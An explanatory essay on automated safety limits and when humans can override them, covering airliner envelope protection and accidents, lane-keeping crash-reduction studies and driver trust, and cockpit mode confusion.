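A hard limit can make a pilot faster by removing the reasons to hold back. In a conventional airliner, pulling too hard can stall the wing or overload the structure, and the cockpit doesn't show the pitch rate or, usually, the load, so a careful pilot approaches the limit gradually. Rogers and his colleagues found it difficult to hit a pitch rate of 3 degrees per second consistently without a lot of practice, and they considered that target impractical for airline crews with no pitch rate display. With a hard limit, the pilot can pull the stick to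 its stop, and the computers find the limit and hold the aircraft there.

The crew of an American Airlines flight pulled up to avoid a mountain near Cali, Colombia, but hit it. Investigators calculated that if the crew had held the best angle of attack perfectly, the aircraft could have passed 300 feet above the point where it hit. The Air Line Pilots Association says computerised controls might have made a difference in this accident.

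The pilot has to trust the limit to get this benefit. Before the tests, no US airline thought it prudent to follow Airbus's instruction to pull the stick fully back, so crews flew a protected aircraft as though it had no protection. United Airlines changed its procedure because of the tests. The maze players in Chaubey and colleagues' study adapted similarly, taking bolder routes once a controller kept them off the walls.

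### When the structure is worth bending

In 1985, a China Airlines Boeing 747SP lost power in one engine high over the Pacific. The crew mishandled the resulting yaw, and the aircraft rolled over and fell into a near-vertical dive. The captain pulled out with about 10,000 feet left. The pull-out reached more than twice the 2.5 g the aircraft was designed for, which an Airbus in normal law would not have allowed. The load damaged the tail, but the aircraft landed.

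How much height the extra load saves depends on the speed $v$, the angle of the dive $\theta$ and the load $n$. If the speed stays constant and the pilot reaches the load at once, the height lost in levelling out is

$$\Delta h=\frac{v^{2}}{g}\,\ln\frac{n-\cos\theta}{n-1}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration of gravity. An aircraft diving at 30 degrees and 180 metres per second needs about 280 metres at 2.5 g and about 150 metres at 3.8 g. US rules require the structure to withstand roughly that higher load before it fails, since they add a safety margin of 50%. A pilot 200 metres above the ground would do better to use the margin.

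Airbus replied that an A320 would never have fallen, because its protections would have kept it level despite the failed engine. The reply is persuasive for that chain of events, but it depends on all the protections working. SKYbrary describes one degraded mode in which the computers no longer limit bank or pitch but still limit load. An aircraft in that mode can fall into a dive, and the pilot then cannot pull out harder than the load limit allows.

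The limit is also cruder than it has to be, because it doesn't change with the airplane's weight. An A320 that takes off at 169,750 pounds can generate lift equal to 2.5 times that weight without exceeding its load limit. Once it has burned enough fuel to weigh 130,000 pounds, the same lift amounts to 3.3 g. With the safety margin included, the committee gets 4.9 g, but it concedes that no engineering analysis supports using more than 3.8 g. It recommends research into a limit that changes with weight, which would let the pilot maneuver harder on many flights without letting anyone overrule the computers.

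### Fifty feet above the Hudson

US Airways Flight 1549 is a harder case. The protection kept the captain from stalling the plane, but it also reduced the effect of his pull on the stick while about 3.5 degrees of angle remained unused. According to the findings listed by FAA (2025), he had kept this protection available by starting the auxiliary power unit, a small extra generator.

Airbus's simulation indicated that the aircraft was in its high-angle protection mode from 150 feet down to the water. In that mode, the computers also damp the slow rising and sinking that can occur as an aircraft trades speed for height and back again. This damping can work against a pilot who wants the nose up at once. The NTSB nevertheless wrote that the aircraft delivered the maximum performance for its weight and configuration at that time, which is hard to reconcile with the unused 3.5 degrees.

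An override switch would probably not have helped. The captain's attention had narrowed, according to the NTSB, and he was flying too slowly. The aircraft has a spoken low-speed warning, but 15 ground-proximity alerts took priority over it. A pilot who doesn't notice that his airspeed is low in those conditions is unlikely to notice that the computers are weakening his commands, find a switch and judge how much further he can pull. If the captain had switched the protection off, he could also have stalled a few metres above the river.

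The NTSB asked for training rather than an override, because Airbus had not taught pilots in its courses that the mode could weaken their commands. Even training might not have changed much that day. In simulators, pilots who knew that both engines would fail met Airbus's targets for touching down on water only once in 12 attempts.

A better remedy may be to let the system use the last few degrees when the aircraft is about to touch down. In a case similar to Flight 1549, an A320's protection stopped the crew from raising the nose before a hard landing at Bilbao in 2001, according to *Sully's Flare on the Hudson*, a discussion on a pilots' forum.

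### When the computer is wrong about the aircraft

The dominance test assumes the assistant knows what state the machine is in. Two accidents show how an override that would pass the test can go wrong when the assistant does not know this.

Reverse thrust and ground spoilers, the panels that dump a wing's lift after landing, are dangerous in the air. Older airliners used a switch on the landing gear to keep pilots from deploying them too early, but pilots could override it. The early A320 was stricter and required weight on the wheels on both sides. In September 1993, an A320 landed in Warsaw in bad weather and skimmed over the water on the runway. Too little weight rested on the wheels, so the computers treated the aircraft as airborne and locked out reverse thrust and the other devices for slowing down. They became available too late for the aircraft to stop on the runway.

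No sensible goal calls for reverse thrust in flight, so the rule was sound. It failed because weight on both sides was only a proxy for being on the ground. Airbus later changed the logic so that weight on one side extends the spoilers slightly, which presses the aircraft down. The Polish investigators suggested examining whether crews should be able to use the devices in an emergency even when the logic blocked them. The A320 still had no such override when Rogers's committee wrote in 1999. Warsaw is the clearest case for one, because the pilots knew they were on the runway and had several seconds to act.

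On Qantas Flight 72, in October 2008, the protection issued a command of its own rather than just blocking one. The A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet when one of its three air data units began sending false spikes, including very high angles of attack. The flight computers compared three measurements of the angle and normally averaged two of them. If one of those two suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by the Australian accident investigator, the ATSB, explains that this worked well except when several spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The computers then accepted a false reading and pushed the nose down to prevent a stall that was not happening.

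The command lasted less than two seconds. It threw almost everyone without a seat belt to the ceiling and injured at least 119 of the 315 people on board, 12 of them seriously. No pilot could have overruled it in time. A second, milder push followed 2 minutes and 41 seconds later, and a cut-out switch might have prevented that one. But the crew would have had to identify the protection as the cause amid many warnings, most of them false.

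The ATSB knew of no other case in more than 28 million flight hours on this family of aircraft, and Airbus rewrote the software. Soft limits are not immune to such faults either. Niedermeier and Lambregts describe a 777 that pitched up to nearly 20 degrees near Perth in 2005, when an accelerometer failed and the software began using another one that had failed earlier. Boeing's design lets the pilot overpower a limit, but a false signal can enter the control system at other points. (False readings did far worse damage on the Boeing 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019.)

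Rogers's committee had already worried about this kind of failure. Airbus was then considering making the aircraft that became the A380 pull up automatically after a terrain warning. The committee pointed out that terrain warnings had gone off in aircraft circling at high altitude, often because the radar altimeter had picked up another aircraft underneath. An automatic climb through other traffic could cause a collision. A designer therefore needs much better evidence about the state of the aircraft to let a protection start manoeuvres on its own than to let it only refuse commands.

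### What the accident figures can show

Most evidence for the benefits of envelope protection comes from an absence of accidents. Niedermeier and Lambregts cite a count of 27 stall accidents in transport operations between 1993 and 2008, which killed 848 people. None involved an aircraft with computerised controls. Two such aircraft, including Air France Flight 447, stalled and crashed soon after the count was published, but in both cases faulty sensor data had kept the protection from working properly.

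The significance of zero accidents depends on how much these aircraft flew. If they made a tenth of the flights, there is about a 6% chance that none of the 27 accidents would involve them by luck alone. If they made a fifth, the chance falls to 0.2%. The comparison is also between newer jets and everything else in service, so some of the difference may come from the airlines and routes.

Airbus states that accidents involving loss of control in flight have fallen by 89% for the latest generations of airliners with envelope protection. The company sells these aircraft, and it gives no baseline or method for the figure. Newer airliners also have different displays, autopilots and wind-shear warnings from older ones, and their crews have had different training, so the protections cannot be credited with the whole 89%. If the other changes alone would have halved the accident rate, the protections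 would have reduced it from 50% of its original level to 11%, a 78% reduction. If the other changes would have cut the rate by 80%, the protections would have reduced it from 20% to 11%, a 45% reduction, which would still be a large benefit.

The figure is even less useful for deciding whether the limits should be hard, because Airbus itself lists the 777 and 787 among the aircraft with envelope protection. Both sets of accident figures support having some limits, but a designer has to rely on arguments and individual cases to choose between hard and soft ones.

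### The unforeseen, and the frightened pilot

The main argument for an override is that designers cannot foresee every contingency. Rogers and his colleagues warn that designing out pilot error may only replace it with designer error. One of their examples is the F-16 fighter. The first designers of its control software did not predict a kind of deep stall that pilots later encountered. The software blocked the control movements pilots needed to escape, so their last option was to eject. The F-16 later got a manual override. A Boeing test director also told Rogers about lightning strikes that had welded both angle-of-attack sensors in place and caused false stall warnings. For this reason, most modern airliners with a stick pusher, a device that forces the nose down before a stall, let the crew disable it. On the Embraer 145, they can do this with one button on the control column.

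The committee also argues that it is wrong to hold captains responsible while software limits what they can do, since US regulations make the captain the final authority over the aircraft. This is a reason to be careful about blame, but it does not show that passengers are safer with an override. Regulators could instead make the manufacturer share the responsibility.

The argument against an override is that pilots are most likely to misuse it just when they might need it. Niedermeier and Lambregts report a 2010 simulator study in which pilots flew an A330 into the swirling wake of another aircraft. Many made the upset worse by moving the stick too hard and too abruptly, although they had been told to expect a possible wake. In 2001, an American Airlines A300, an older type without full envelope protection, crashed near New York after excessive rudder inputs broke off its tail fin.

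Both arguments are partly right, and an example with invented numbers shows where they conflict. Suppose that pilots run into a limit 1,000 times and the limit is wrong 10 times. If pilots correctly override it in half of those 10 cases, the override prevents 5 accidents. If every unjustified override caused an accident, pilots would have to misuse it in fewer than about 1 in 200 of the other 990 cases for it to do more good than harm. These proportions probably favor the override, because the limits on modern airliners are very rarely wrong.

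The calculation depends on the limit, however, because a needless override does not always cause an accident. Past the stalling angle, a wing produces less lift, so pulling further serves no goal that a pilot is likely to have. Pilots need a way to override a hard limit close to that angle only in case the sensors fail. Exceeding the load limit, by contrast, allows a tighter turn. It risks bending the aircraft, but a brief excess usually stays within the safety margin, and the risk can be worth taking when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The dominance test thus supports a hard limit on angle of attack much more strongly than one on load.

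A pilot can exceed a soft limit immediately by pulling harder, but the limit measures only force, so it can't distinguish a deliberate pull from a frightened one. A separate switch is difficult to use by accident, but it takes time. The committee's preferred design would give the pilot the full performance the limit allows with one pull, as on an Airbus, and add an "instinctive cut-out" switch for exceeding the limit. This design would suit a long dive or a runway like Warsaw's better than the last 50 feet over a river, when the pilot has little time to use the switch.

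Thrust is the easiest case, because if a pilot turns out not to have needed the extra thrust, the main harm is usually some added engine wear. Some airlines set their engine computers to withhold part of the available thrust, because lower settings save fuel and reduce wear. One A319 operator allowed its pilots 22,000 pounds per engine when the aircraft was certified for 23,500. In a simulated wind shear after take-off, about 10% more thrust reduced an A320's average loss of height from 495 to 395 feet. McDonnell Douglas instead put a bar across the throttles of its MD-90 that pilots can push through to get more than 30,000 pounds from an engine normally rated at 25,000 or 28,000. The engine still has its protection against overspeeding.

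## Does lane-keeping prevent crashes, and do drivers trust it enough to leave it on?

Most drivers first encounter lane-keeping on the road, whereas airline pilots study their aircraft's protections before flying with them. *Driver assist technology saves lives* (Haghani, Vij and colleagues, 2025) reports that many people learn such systems by trial and error, and that many leave the dealership without knowing which safety features their new car has. Drivers can overpower lane-keeping by gripping the wheel, which makes it a soft limit, and they can usually switch it off. The number of crashes it prevents therefore depends partly on how many drivers leave it on.

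### From the camera to the wheel

Lane-keeping software uses the camera's measurements to divide the car's distance from the nearer line, $d$, by the speed of its drift, $v$. The result is the time to line crossing:

$$t=\frac{d}{v}$$

A car 0.4 metres from the line and drifting at 0.5 metres per second has 0.8 seconds left. Once the time drops below a threshold, the power steering adds a small torque, or turning force, to bring the car back, and then lets go. (The barrier rule in the earlier lane-edge example, with its constant of 1 per second, amounts to keeping this time at one second or more.)

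Passingham writes in *Is technology ruining new cars?*, an article for the British consumer organisation Which?, that lane-keeping typically stops acting while the indicator is on. The indicator is a crude signal of the driver's goal, because the system needlessly pushes a driver who changes lanes without indicating and doesn't help one who falls asleep with the indicator on. The European Commission lets carmakers use other clues to the driver's intention, but examiners must check that these don't suppress the correction when the driver drifts unintentionally.

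Lane centring is a different system from lane-keeping, although many cars have both. In *Estimating Effectiveness of Lane Keeping Assist Systems in Fatal Road Departure Crashes*, a study for the US road safety agency NHTSA, Scharber (2024) describes lane-keeping as momentary support near a line and lane centring as continuous support that holds the car in the middle of the lane. Lane-keeping needs only a limit, while lane centring assumes a goal because it steers as if the driver always wanted to be in the middle.

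Drivers often want a different position in the lane from the one the system keeps. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Performance Evaluation of Lane Keeping Assist on Modern Production Vehicles*, found that skilled drivers tend to keep slightly to the inside of a bend, whereas the systems they recorded drifted outwards. The average effect was small. Their formula gives about 8 centimetres of added drift for a bend with a radius of 100 metres.

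### When the lines mislead

A driver who comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road will usually cross the line to leave room, often without indicating. Lane-keeping may then push the car back towards the cyclist. Passingham says the systems make mistakes on narrow roads and often fail to account for cyclists and parked cars. He interviewed a 75-year-old woman from Greater Manchester who found it "terrifying" when her Hyundai corrected her steering as she crossed the centre line to pass parked cars.

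In such cases, the camera has detected the line correctly, but the system is wrong about what the driver is doing. At roadworks, the lines themselves can be the problem. Haghani and colleagues mention that drivers get frequent warnings or corrections that feel unnecessary at roadworks, on winding roads and where markings are faded.

Wang and colleagues looked for failures in more than 200 hours of driving in Florida and over 80 hours from volunteers around the world, covering more than 60 car models. They use the term lane-keeping, but they mostly measured how well the cars stayed centred. On clear, nearly straight roads with good markings, the cars stayed within 0.2 metres of the middle. Faded lines, poor contrast between paint and pavement, and sharp bends were most strongly linked to failure. On a pale road with white lines, one car strayed 0.4 metres to the right and then 0.8 metres to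 the left, just as a large truck was passing on the left.

A Hyundai Ioniq 5 using lane-keeping ran 1.2 metres wide on a sharp bend. Wang and colleagues suspect the cause was a safety limit on the steering torque or on how fast the wheel can turn. If they are right, designers face a trade-off, because a system weak enough for any driver to overpower may be too weak to steer through a sharp bend. The study compares failures with a similar amount of normal driving, so it shows where the systems fail but not how often.

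### Counting crashes that did not happen

No police report records a crash that lane-keeping prevented. Researchers instead compare cars that have the system with cars that don't, but the two groups may cover different distances. To allow for this, they also count a type of crash that lane-keeping shouldn't affect, usually one in which another car hits the vehicle from behind. The estimated reduction is

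$$E=1-\frac{R_{1}/C_{1}}{R_{0}/C_{0}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of cars that ran off the road and $C$ is the number that another car struck from behind. The subscript is 1 for cars with lane-keeping and 0 for cars without it.

The largest studies come from PARTS, a partnership between carmakers and NHTSA. It linked equipment records for 98 million vehicles from nine manufacturers to police reports from 16 US states, and identified 7.7 million vehicles involved in crashes. PARTS's *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) lists 31,408 road departures and 202,283 rear strikes for cars with lane-keeping but no lane centring, and 133,761 and 586,899 for cars with no lane system. Comparing the ratio of road departures to rear strikes in the two groups gives a 32% reduction in road departures for cars with lane-keeping.

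After adjusting for the car's age and type, the driver, the weather and other factors, PARTS estimated the reduction at 5%, with a 95% confidence interval of 3% to 8%. Most of the raw difference therefore had other causes, such as lane-keeping being more common on newer cars, which tend to crash less anyway. For model years from 2020 onwards, too few cars lacked the equipment for a good comparison, so the researchers assumed that the trend among older unequipped cars had continued. Because the estimate is small and depends on such a large correction, it could easily be off by a few points.

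A second report, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* (2025), divides the results by severity. In the table, the results for lane systems cover single-vehicle road departures, and those for automatic braking cover crashes into the vehicle ahead.

| Equipment | All crashes | Moderate or worse injury | Fatal or serious injury |
|---|---|---|---|
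| Lane warning only | No significant reduction | No significant reduction | No significant reduction |
| Warning and lane-keeping | 5.3% | 9.2% | No significant reduction |
| Warning, lane-keeping and lane centring | 4.4% | 10.6% | 12% |
| Automatic braking | 49.1% | 55.3% | 41.8% |

A warning alone had little measurable effect. Lane centring had no clear added benefit over lane-keeping, since the intervals for the two groups overlap almost completely.

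Two other American studies found larger effects. UMTRI (2026), a research institute at the University of Michigan, matched about 12 million General Motors vehicles to over 700,000 crashes in 18 states. Lane-keeping reduced road departures with injuries by 14%, and automatic braking reduced rear-end crashes with injuries by 57%. Scharber looked only at fatal road departures and estimated that lane-keeping reduced them by 24%, with an interval from 2% to 42%. She warns that other equipment on the same cars, such as automatic braking, may explain part of this reduction.

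Which crashes were counted may also matter. Scharber left out cars that had lost traction or swerved to avoid something, while PARTS used a broader definition. Lane-keeping can do little for a car sliding on ice, so counting such crashes makes the system look less effective. Even so, the 12% that PARTS found for fatal or serious crashes is well inside Scharber's interval, so the two results don't contradict each other.

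The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that US insurers fund, found 44% fewer lane-departure crashes among Nissan Rogues with lane centring and lane-departure prevention than among Rogues without them. But the package's apparent benefit was the same on slow roads, where it offers little help, as on fast ones. The researchers concluded that other characteristics of the cars or their drivers were responsible, possibly including better headlights.

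Some European figures are much higher. *The effectiveness of lane departure warning systems* (2017) compared Volvos in Sweden with and without lane systems, and IIHS's *Lane departure warning, blind spot detection help drivers avoid trouble* gives its result as 53% fewer relevant injury crashes. Scharber left this study out of her main comparison, along with others that had small samples or too few controls. Haghani and colleagues cite a recent international study in which lane-keeping reduced crashes by 19.1% and automatic braking by only 10.7%, the reverse of the American ranking. They also report that automatic braking reduces rear-end crashes by 50%, so the 10.7% probably covers a wider range of crashes.

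The best current estimate is that lane-keeping prevents about 5% of road departures and about 9% to 14% of those that injure someone. That is still worthwhile because lane systems could address up to 23% of fatal crashes involving passenger vehicles, according to IIHS's *Fewer drivers are opting out of lane departure prevention* (2024). Preventing a tenth of those would reduce all fatal crashes by about 2%.

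### Why automatic braking does better

Some drivers had switched lane-keeping off, and neither PARTS nor Scharber could tell which. This lowers the measured effect, but it cannot explain most of the gap between lane-keeping and automatic braking. If only half the systems were on, as IIHS found in an early survey, and the drivers who had switched them off were otherwise like the rest, a measured reduction of 5.3% would mean about 10.6% for the systems that were on. That is still less than a quarter of the figure for automatic braking.

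A more important difference is how much designers can assume about the driver's goal. Hardly anyone wants to hit the car in front, so automatic braking passes something close to the dominance test and can brake hard. But people cross lane lines for many good reasons, so designers have to keep the steering correction weak enough for the driver to resist.

Braking also leaves the car slower or stopped, whereas a steering correction immediately returns control to the driver. IIHS's *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that incapacitation, such as falling asleep or becoming ill, played a part in a third of lane-drift crashes. If the correction doesn't wake the driver, the car will soon drift again.

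Lane-keeping also works in fewer places, because it needs visible markings and a minimum speed, which Scharber puts at an average of 36 miles per hour for 2023 model-year cars. About a quarter of the fatal road departures in 2022 were on roads with speed limits below 40. In *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2026), PARTS looked for other weak spots in 78,607 road departures. Cars with the full set of lane systems were over-represented in crashes where the driver was 65 or older, and in crashes on roads with three lanes or with five or more. These findings are leads for further research, since the study did not measure effectiveness.

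The method may explain part of the gap. Road departures happen on fast rural roads more often than rear-end crashes do, so crashes in which a car is struck from behind are a less suitable control for them. Automatic braking's effectiveness also rose from 46% in older cars to 52% in newer ones, while PARTS found no significant change for lane systems.

### Trust that fits the machine

Trust here means a person's willingness to rely on a system, and it is well calibrated when it matches the system's reliability. Drivers under-trust lane-keeping when they rely on it too little, for example by switching off a correction that would have helped, and over-trust it when they rely on it too much, for example by looking at a phone while the car steers. The same driver can do both, since lane-keeping may be reliable on a motorway but far less reliable on a country lane.

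Drivers can trust a system too little even when it is usually right. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a driver crosses a lane line 1,000 times a year, only twice by accident. The system always corrects the accidental crossings and leaves 95% of the deliberate ones alone. The driver gets two useful corrections and about 50 needless ones. The system handles about 95% of the crossings correctly, but about 96% of its corrections are wrong. The driver also never sees the crashes that the two useful corrections may have prevented.

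Switching lane-keeping off can be rational, depending on how annoying or dangerous the 50 corrections are. But a driver who switches it off after one bad experience on a narrow road, then drives home tired on a motorway without it, probably loses more than they gain.

### From half the cars to nearly nine in ten

For its 2017 report, IIHS checked 983 vehicles from nine manufacturers that owners had brought in for service. Only 51% had their lane systems on, compared with 90% or more for other crash-avoidance systems. In the 2024 study, IIHS checked nearly 2,400 vehicles around Washington, D.C., and found lane systems on in 87%. The steering function was on in 76% of vehicles, and another 11% had only the warning on.

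The institute's president, David Harkey, sees this as a sign of growing awareness that such systems improve safety, and as a success for the carmakers. But the systems had also changed. Warning-only systems, which were the most common type in the earlier study and the least likely to be on, had almost disappeared by 2024.

Alerts had become gentler too. In the earlier study, 54% of warning systems that vibrated the seat or steering wheel were on, against 46% of those that beeped. By 2024, four of the six carmakers in the study mainly used vibration or let the driver choose it, and systems from the other two were on substantially less often. People also dislike noisy speed warnings, with visual ones on in 71% of vehicles and audible ones in 14%. Still, the eight-point gap between vibration and beeping is much smaller than the 36-point rise in use between the two studies.

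By 2024, the off switch had also moved into a menu in a little more than half the vehicles. In the earlier study, only one model, the Volvo XC90, had a menu switch, and 86% of those cars had the system on, almost the same as the 2024 rate for all cars. IIHS again found that systems with a menu switch were more likely to be on. One Volvo model is weak evidence, because its buyers may care more than most about safety, but the menu probably accounts for a good part of the rise.

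If so, much of the apparent acceptance is inertia. Drivers who dislike the corrections but can't find the menu to turn them off count as users, and so do those who have forgotten that the system exists. To measure trust, researchers would have to watch whether drivers go along with the steering corrections that are right and resist those that are wrong.

Harkey expects higher use to prevent more crashes. If the benefit grows in proportion to use, an increase in use from 51% to 76% would raise a 5% reduction in crashes to about 7.5%. The PARTS data end in 2023 and are too imprecise to confirm or rule out a change of that size.

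In a January 2025 Which? survey of 1,584 car owners in the UK, 42% said they switched lane-keeping off at least some of the time, and 34% said the same of automatic braking. These figures are compatible with the American ones, because someone who switches lane-keeping off on one trip in ten counts toward the 42% but would probably be recorded as a user at an American dealership. British roads are also often narrower, with more parked cars to steer around.

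Haghani and colleagues report that one in five drivers in Australia whose cars have assistance features has switched off at least one of them. They found that lane-keeping was disabled most often, at nearly 45%. That cannot be a share of all these drivers, because only 20% had switched anything off. If it is a share of those who had, only about 9% of all the drivers had disabled lane-keeping.

### Sharing the wheel with lane centring

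With lane centring, the opposite worry is that people will rely on it too much. Letting the driver steer a little without the system switching off might help prevent this. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 owners who regularly used lane centring. The Ford and Nissan systems keep helping when the driver moves to one side of the lane. The Tesla and General Motors systems stop centring the car, and the Tesla driver has to switch the system back on.

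The owners watched videos showing the view from behind the wheel of a car with the system on. In one, the car passed a pickup whose trailer was touching the lane line. Owners of systems that allow shared steering were 40% less likely than the other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, and 48% less likely when the pickup and trailer had been weaving. They were also 26% to 29% more likely to say they would steer to one side of their lane while passing.

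Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people hesitate to steer if they will have to reactivate the system every time. This would be a bad side effect of giving way completely to the driver, because it makes even a small correction a nuisance. Most owners believed their system allowed shared steering even when it didn't, so they may start hesitating without noticing that the need to reactivate the system is the reason.

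The survey recorded what people said they would do. They had also chosen their own cars, so brand is a serious alternative explanation. IIHS's *Despite warnings, many people treat partially automated vehicles as self-driving* found that users of the General Motors and Tesla systems were more likely than Nissan users to take their hands off the wheel or their eyes off the road. It attributes this partly to marketing, such as General Motors commercials in which drivers clap along to a song. However, the two groups gave similar answers about keeping their hands on the wheel when the road was clear. A general difference between brands should have affected those answers too, so Mueller's explanation remains plausible.

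### After a month of lane centring

People can come to trust a system more even if it doesn't improve. IIHS and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lent cars to 20 volunteers for a month and recorded how often they took both hands off the wheel or paid attention to things like a phone. Ten drove a Range Rover Evoque and ten a Volvo S90, according to Hagerty's *Acclimation to partial autonomy can be dangerous, study shows*. Both cars had adaptive cruise control, which manages speed and following distance, but only the Volvo had lane centring.

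IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that using the assistance at first made little or no difference to drivers' engagement compared with driving manually. After a month, drivers using the Volvo's lane centring were more than twice as likely to show signs of disengagement as at the start, and more than 12 times as likely to have both hands off the wheel as when driving manually. Adaptive cruise control alone had a weaker effect.

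Only ten people drove the car with lane centring, so the exact multiples are uncertain. *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* applied the same analysis to 29 people in three groups, who drove for four weeks. All three groups were more distracted with lane centring than without it. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* adds that some drivers became more distracted over time, while others were more distracted from the start.

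The same article describes a study of Tesla's Autopilot, which reminded drivers to pay attention when it detected no force on the steering wheel. Many drivers quickly learned the timing of the reminders and responded just often enough to prevent stronger warnings. Some did this so they could keep doing whatever was distracting them. A designer who counted only the stronger warnings would have concluded that these drivers were paying more attention.

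None of these studies was designed to test whether the distraction caused crashes. Looking away for longer may be harmless while the car steers well, but the driver still has to notice when it stops steering well. Ordinary lane-keeping gives people less chance to develop the habit of looking away. It does nothing while the car is well inside the lane, so a driver who stops steering soon notices the car drifting.

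### On again at every start

The European Commission requires emergency lane-keeping to come back on in full every time the driver starts the car, so a driver can switch it off for only one trip at a time. If there is an off switch, using it must take at least two deliberate actions, such as pressing and holding a button or confirming a choice in a menu. A warning light must stay on while the function is off. Drivers must also have an easy way to silence the audible warning without losing the steering correction, which is sensible because people dislike the beeping.

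The main argument for this default is that people forget to switch the system back on. The cars in the 2017 IIHS study kept the last setting, so a driver who switched the system off for roadworks would be without it until they remembered to turn it on again. Someone getting drowsy is unlikely to remember. Under the European rule, the system comes back on by itself, and a driver who doesn't want it needs only a few seconds per trip to switch it off.

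The argument against switching lane-keeping back on at every start is that it treats a driver's considered decision to turn it off like an oversight. A driver who meets parked cars and cyclists on the same narrow street every morning may have good reason to turn the system off, but has to do so again every day. After a few weeks, the two actions needed to turn it off become a habit, and the driver may perform them before a long motorway journey as well. The default also makes a bad system harder to spot, because a survey of cars at start-up would find lane-keeping on in all of them, including those whose drivers can't stand the corrections.

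The default therefore works better the less often the system interferes without cause. The law requires emergency steering only at solid lines, but many cars also have an ordinary lane-keeping function that guides the driver back towards the middle of the lane outside emergencies. No law requires this function, but Euro NCAP, the European crash-test organisation, deducts points from cars that lack it or don't turn it on by default.

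Passingham reports that in many cars, drivers can't switch off the ordinary function without also losing the emergency one. A driver who turns it off because of constant nudging on country roads therefore also loses the protection against running off a motorway. The case for an automatic restart is much stronger for the emergency function than for the ordinary one, and separate switches would let carmakers treat them differently.

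Carmakers also have a commercial reason to make their systems intervene early. Yousif Al-Ani of Thatcham Research, which assesses cars for British insurers, told Passingham that making a car the safest to insure often conflicts with minimising false interventions. Euro NCAP's technical director, Richard Schram, conceded that some lane systems had been too aggressive or had acted against the driver's will, "creating additional risks and annoyance". Euro NCAP announced that from January 2026 its tests would include substantial driving on real roads and would consider driver-friendliness. A carmaker could then lose points for a system that passes on the test track but pushes drivers back towards parked cars.

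## Do users know when the assistant is acting?

European rules require a warning light in any car whose driver has switched off emergency lane-keeping. Without the light, a driver who forgot the system was off would find out only by drifting over the line. How a machine responds to a command often depends on its mode, for example on whether a protection is working. The driver's mistake is a case of mode confusion, which is a user's mistaken belief about the mode.

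### One command, two effects

Suppose a machine is in mode $m$, the user believes it is in mode $\hat m$, and $f(m,u)$ is what the machine does with command $u$ in mode $m$. The user is confused whenever $\hat m$ and $m$ differ, but the confusion has no effect until the user gives a command for which

$$f(\hat m,u)\neq f(m,u)$$

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, describe the resulting mode error, in which the user carries out an intention in the way that suits one mode while the device is in another. Norman's lost manuscript, which a user deleted by typing "edit" in the wrong mode, is an example. The textbook chapter *Mode Error in Supervisory Control* classes such errors as a joint breakdown of person and machine, because they require both a user's mistake and a machine that treats the same input differently in different modes.

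The Airbus A330's flight controls have this property. In normal law, the computers keep the wing from stalling. After certain faults they switch to alternate law, which has fewer protections. This diagram shows what happens to the same pull on the stick if the fault has removed the stall protection:

```
                airspeed readings disagree
 NORMAL LAW  ------------------------------>  ALTERNATE LAW
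     |                                              |
     | stick fully back                             | stick fully back
     v                                              v
 angle of attack stops                        angle keeps rising,
 short of the stall                           and the wing can stall
```

The pilot does not choose the move from left to right and may not notice it. For gentle commands, the two laws feel almost the same. *Final Report on the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), by the French accident investigator BEA, covers Air France Flight 447 and describes the difference in pitch response as slight in most conditions. A pilot who wrongly believes that the protection is working can therefore give many ordinary commands without discovering the mistake.

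### Why rare corrections are easy to lose track of

A driver notices at once when power steering fails, because it helps with every turn. But stall protection does nothing on an ordinary flight, so the pilot can't feel whether it is working.

The protection is also more likely to be missing when the pilot needs it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it is missing on one flight in 10,000 and pilots pull hard enough to need it equally often. If the two events were unrelated, they would coincide once in 100 million flights. But if the fault that removes the protection also startles one pilot in ten into pulling hard, they coincide once in 100,000 flights, a thousand times as often.

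Designers have good reason to withdraw a protection when its sensors fail, as the false nose-down commands on Qantas Flight 72 showed. But the user then has to keep track of a change that nobody in the cockpit made. Sarter and Woods point out that early automated devices changed mode only in response to the operator's actions. Modern cockpits can also change mode when the aircraft reaches a preset altitude, or to prevent an unsafe state. A pilot can therefore make a mode error by doing nothing when they should step in.

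### Twenty pilots and an aborted take-off

Sarter and Woods asked 20 airline pilots to fly a simulated trip with events that tested their understanding of the automation. In one event, they had to abort the take-off. Thirteen of the 20 did not realise that the autothrottle, which sets engine power automatically, was controlling the thrust, so they did not disconnect it. In the debriefing, some of these pilots could describe the active settings correctly, but they had not used that knowledge in time. Only four of the 20 handled the automation entirely correctly, and one of those four was following the standard procedure without understanding what the system was doing.

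In another test, air traffic control told the pilots to leave the automatic approach mode at once to avoid a collision. Most pilots knew only one of the several ways to do this, and 14 thought they could use at least one inappropriate method that could have delayed them. The researchers chose these situations to expose gaps in understanding, so the results do not show how often pilots get modes wrong on ordinary flights.

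Sarter and Woods also describe how such a gap contributed to the crash of an A320 at Bangalore in 1990. The pilot selected a lower altitude, apparently unaware that the aircraft was within 200 feet of the altitude he had selected before. Within that range, selecting a lower altitude also started open descent, a mode in which the engines idle and the autopilot lowers the nose to keep up speed. The crew discovered this 10 seconds before impact, too late to recover.

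This research is more than 30 years old, but Barshi writes in a more recent article on automation that aviation still struggles with such surprises.

### Minus thirty-two

In January 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg hit high ground while descending at about 3,300 feet per minute. The planned descent angle was roughly 3.3 degrees, so the crew may have entered the right number in the wrong mode. The same knob set both the descent angle and the vertical speed, and a button switched between them. The original display showed "-32" for both 3.2 degrees and 3,200 feet per minute, although at an approach speed of 140 knots, 3.2 degrees is only about 790 feet per minute.

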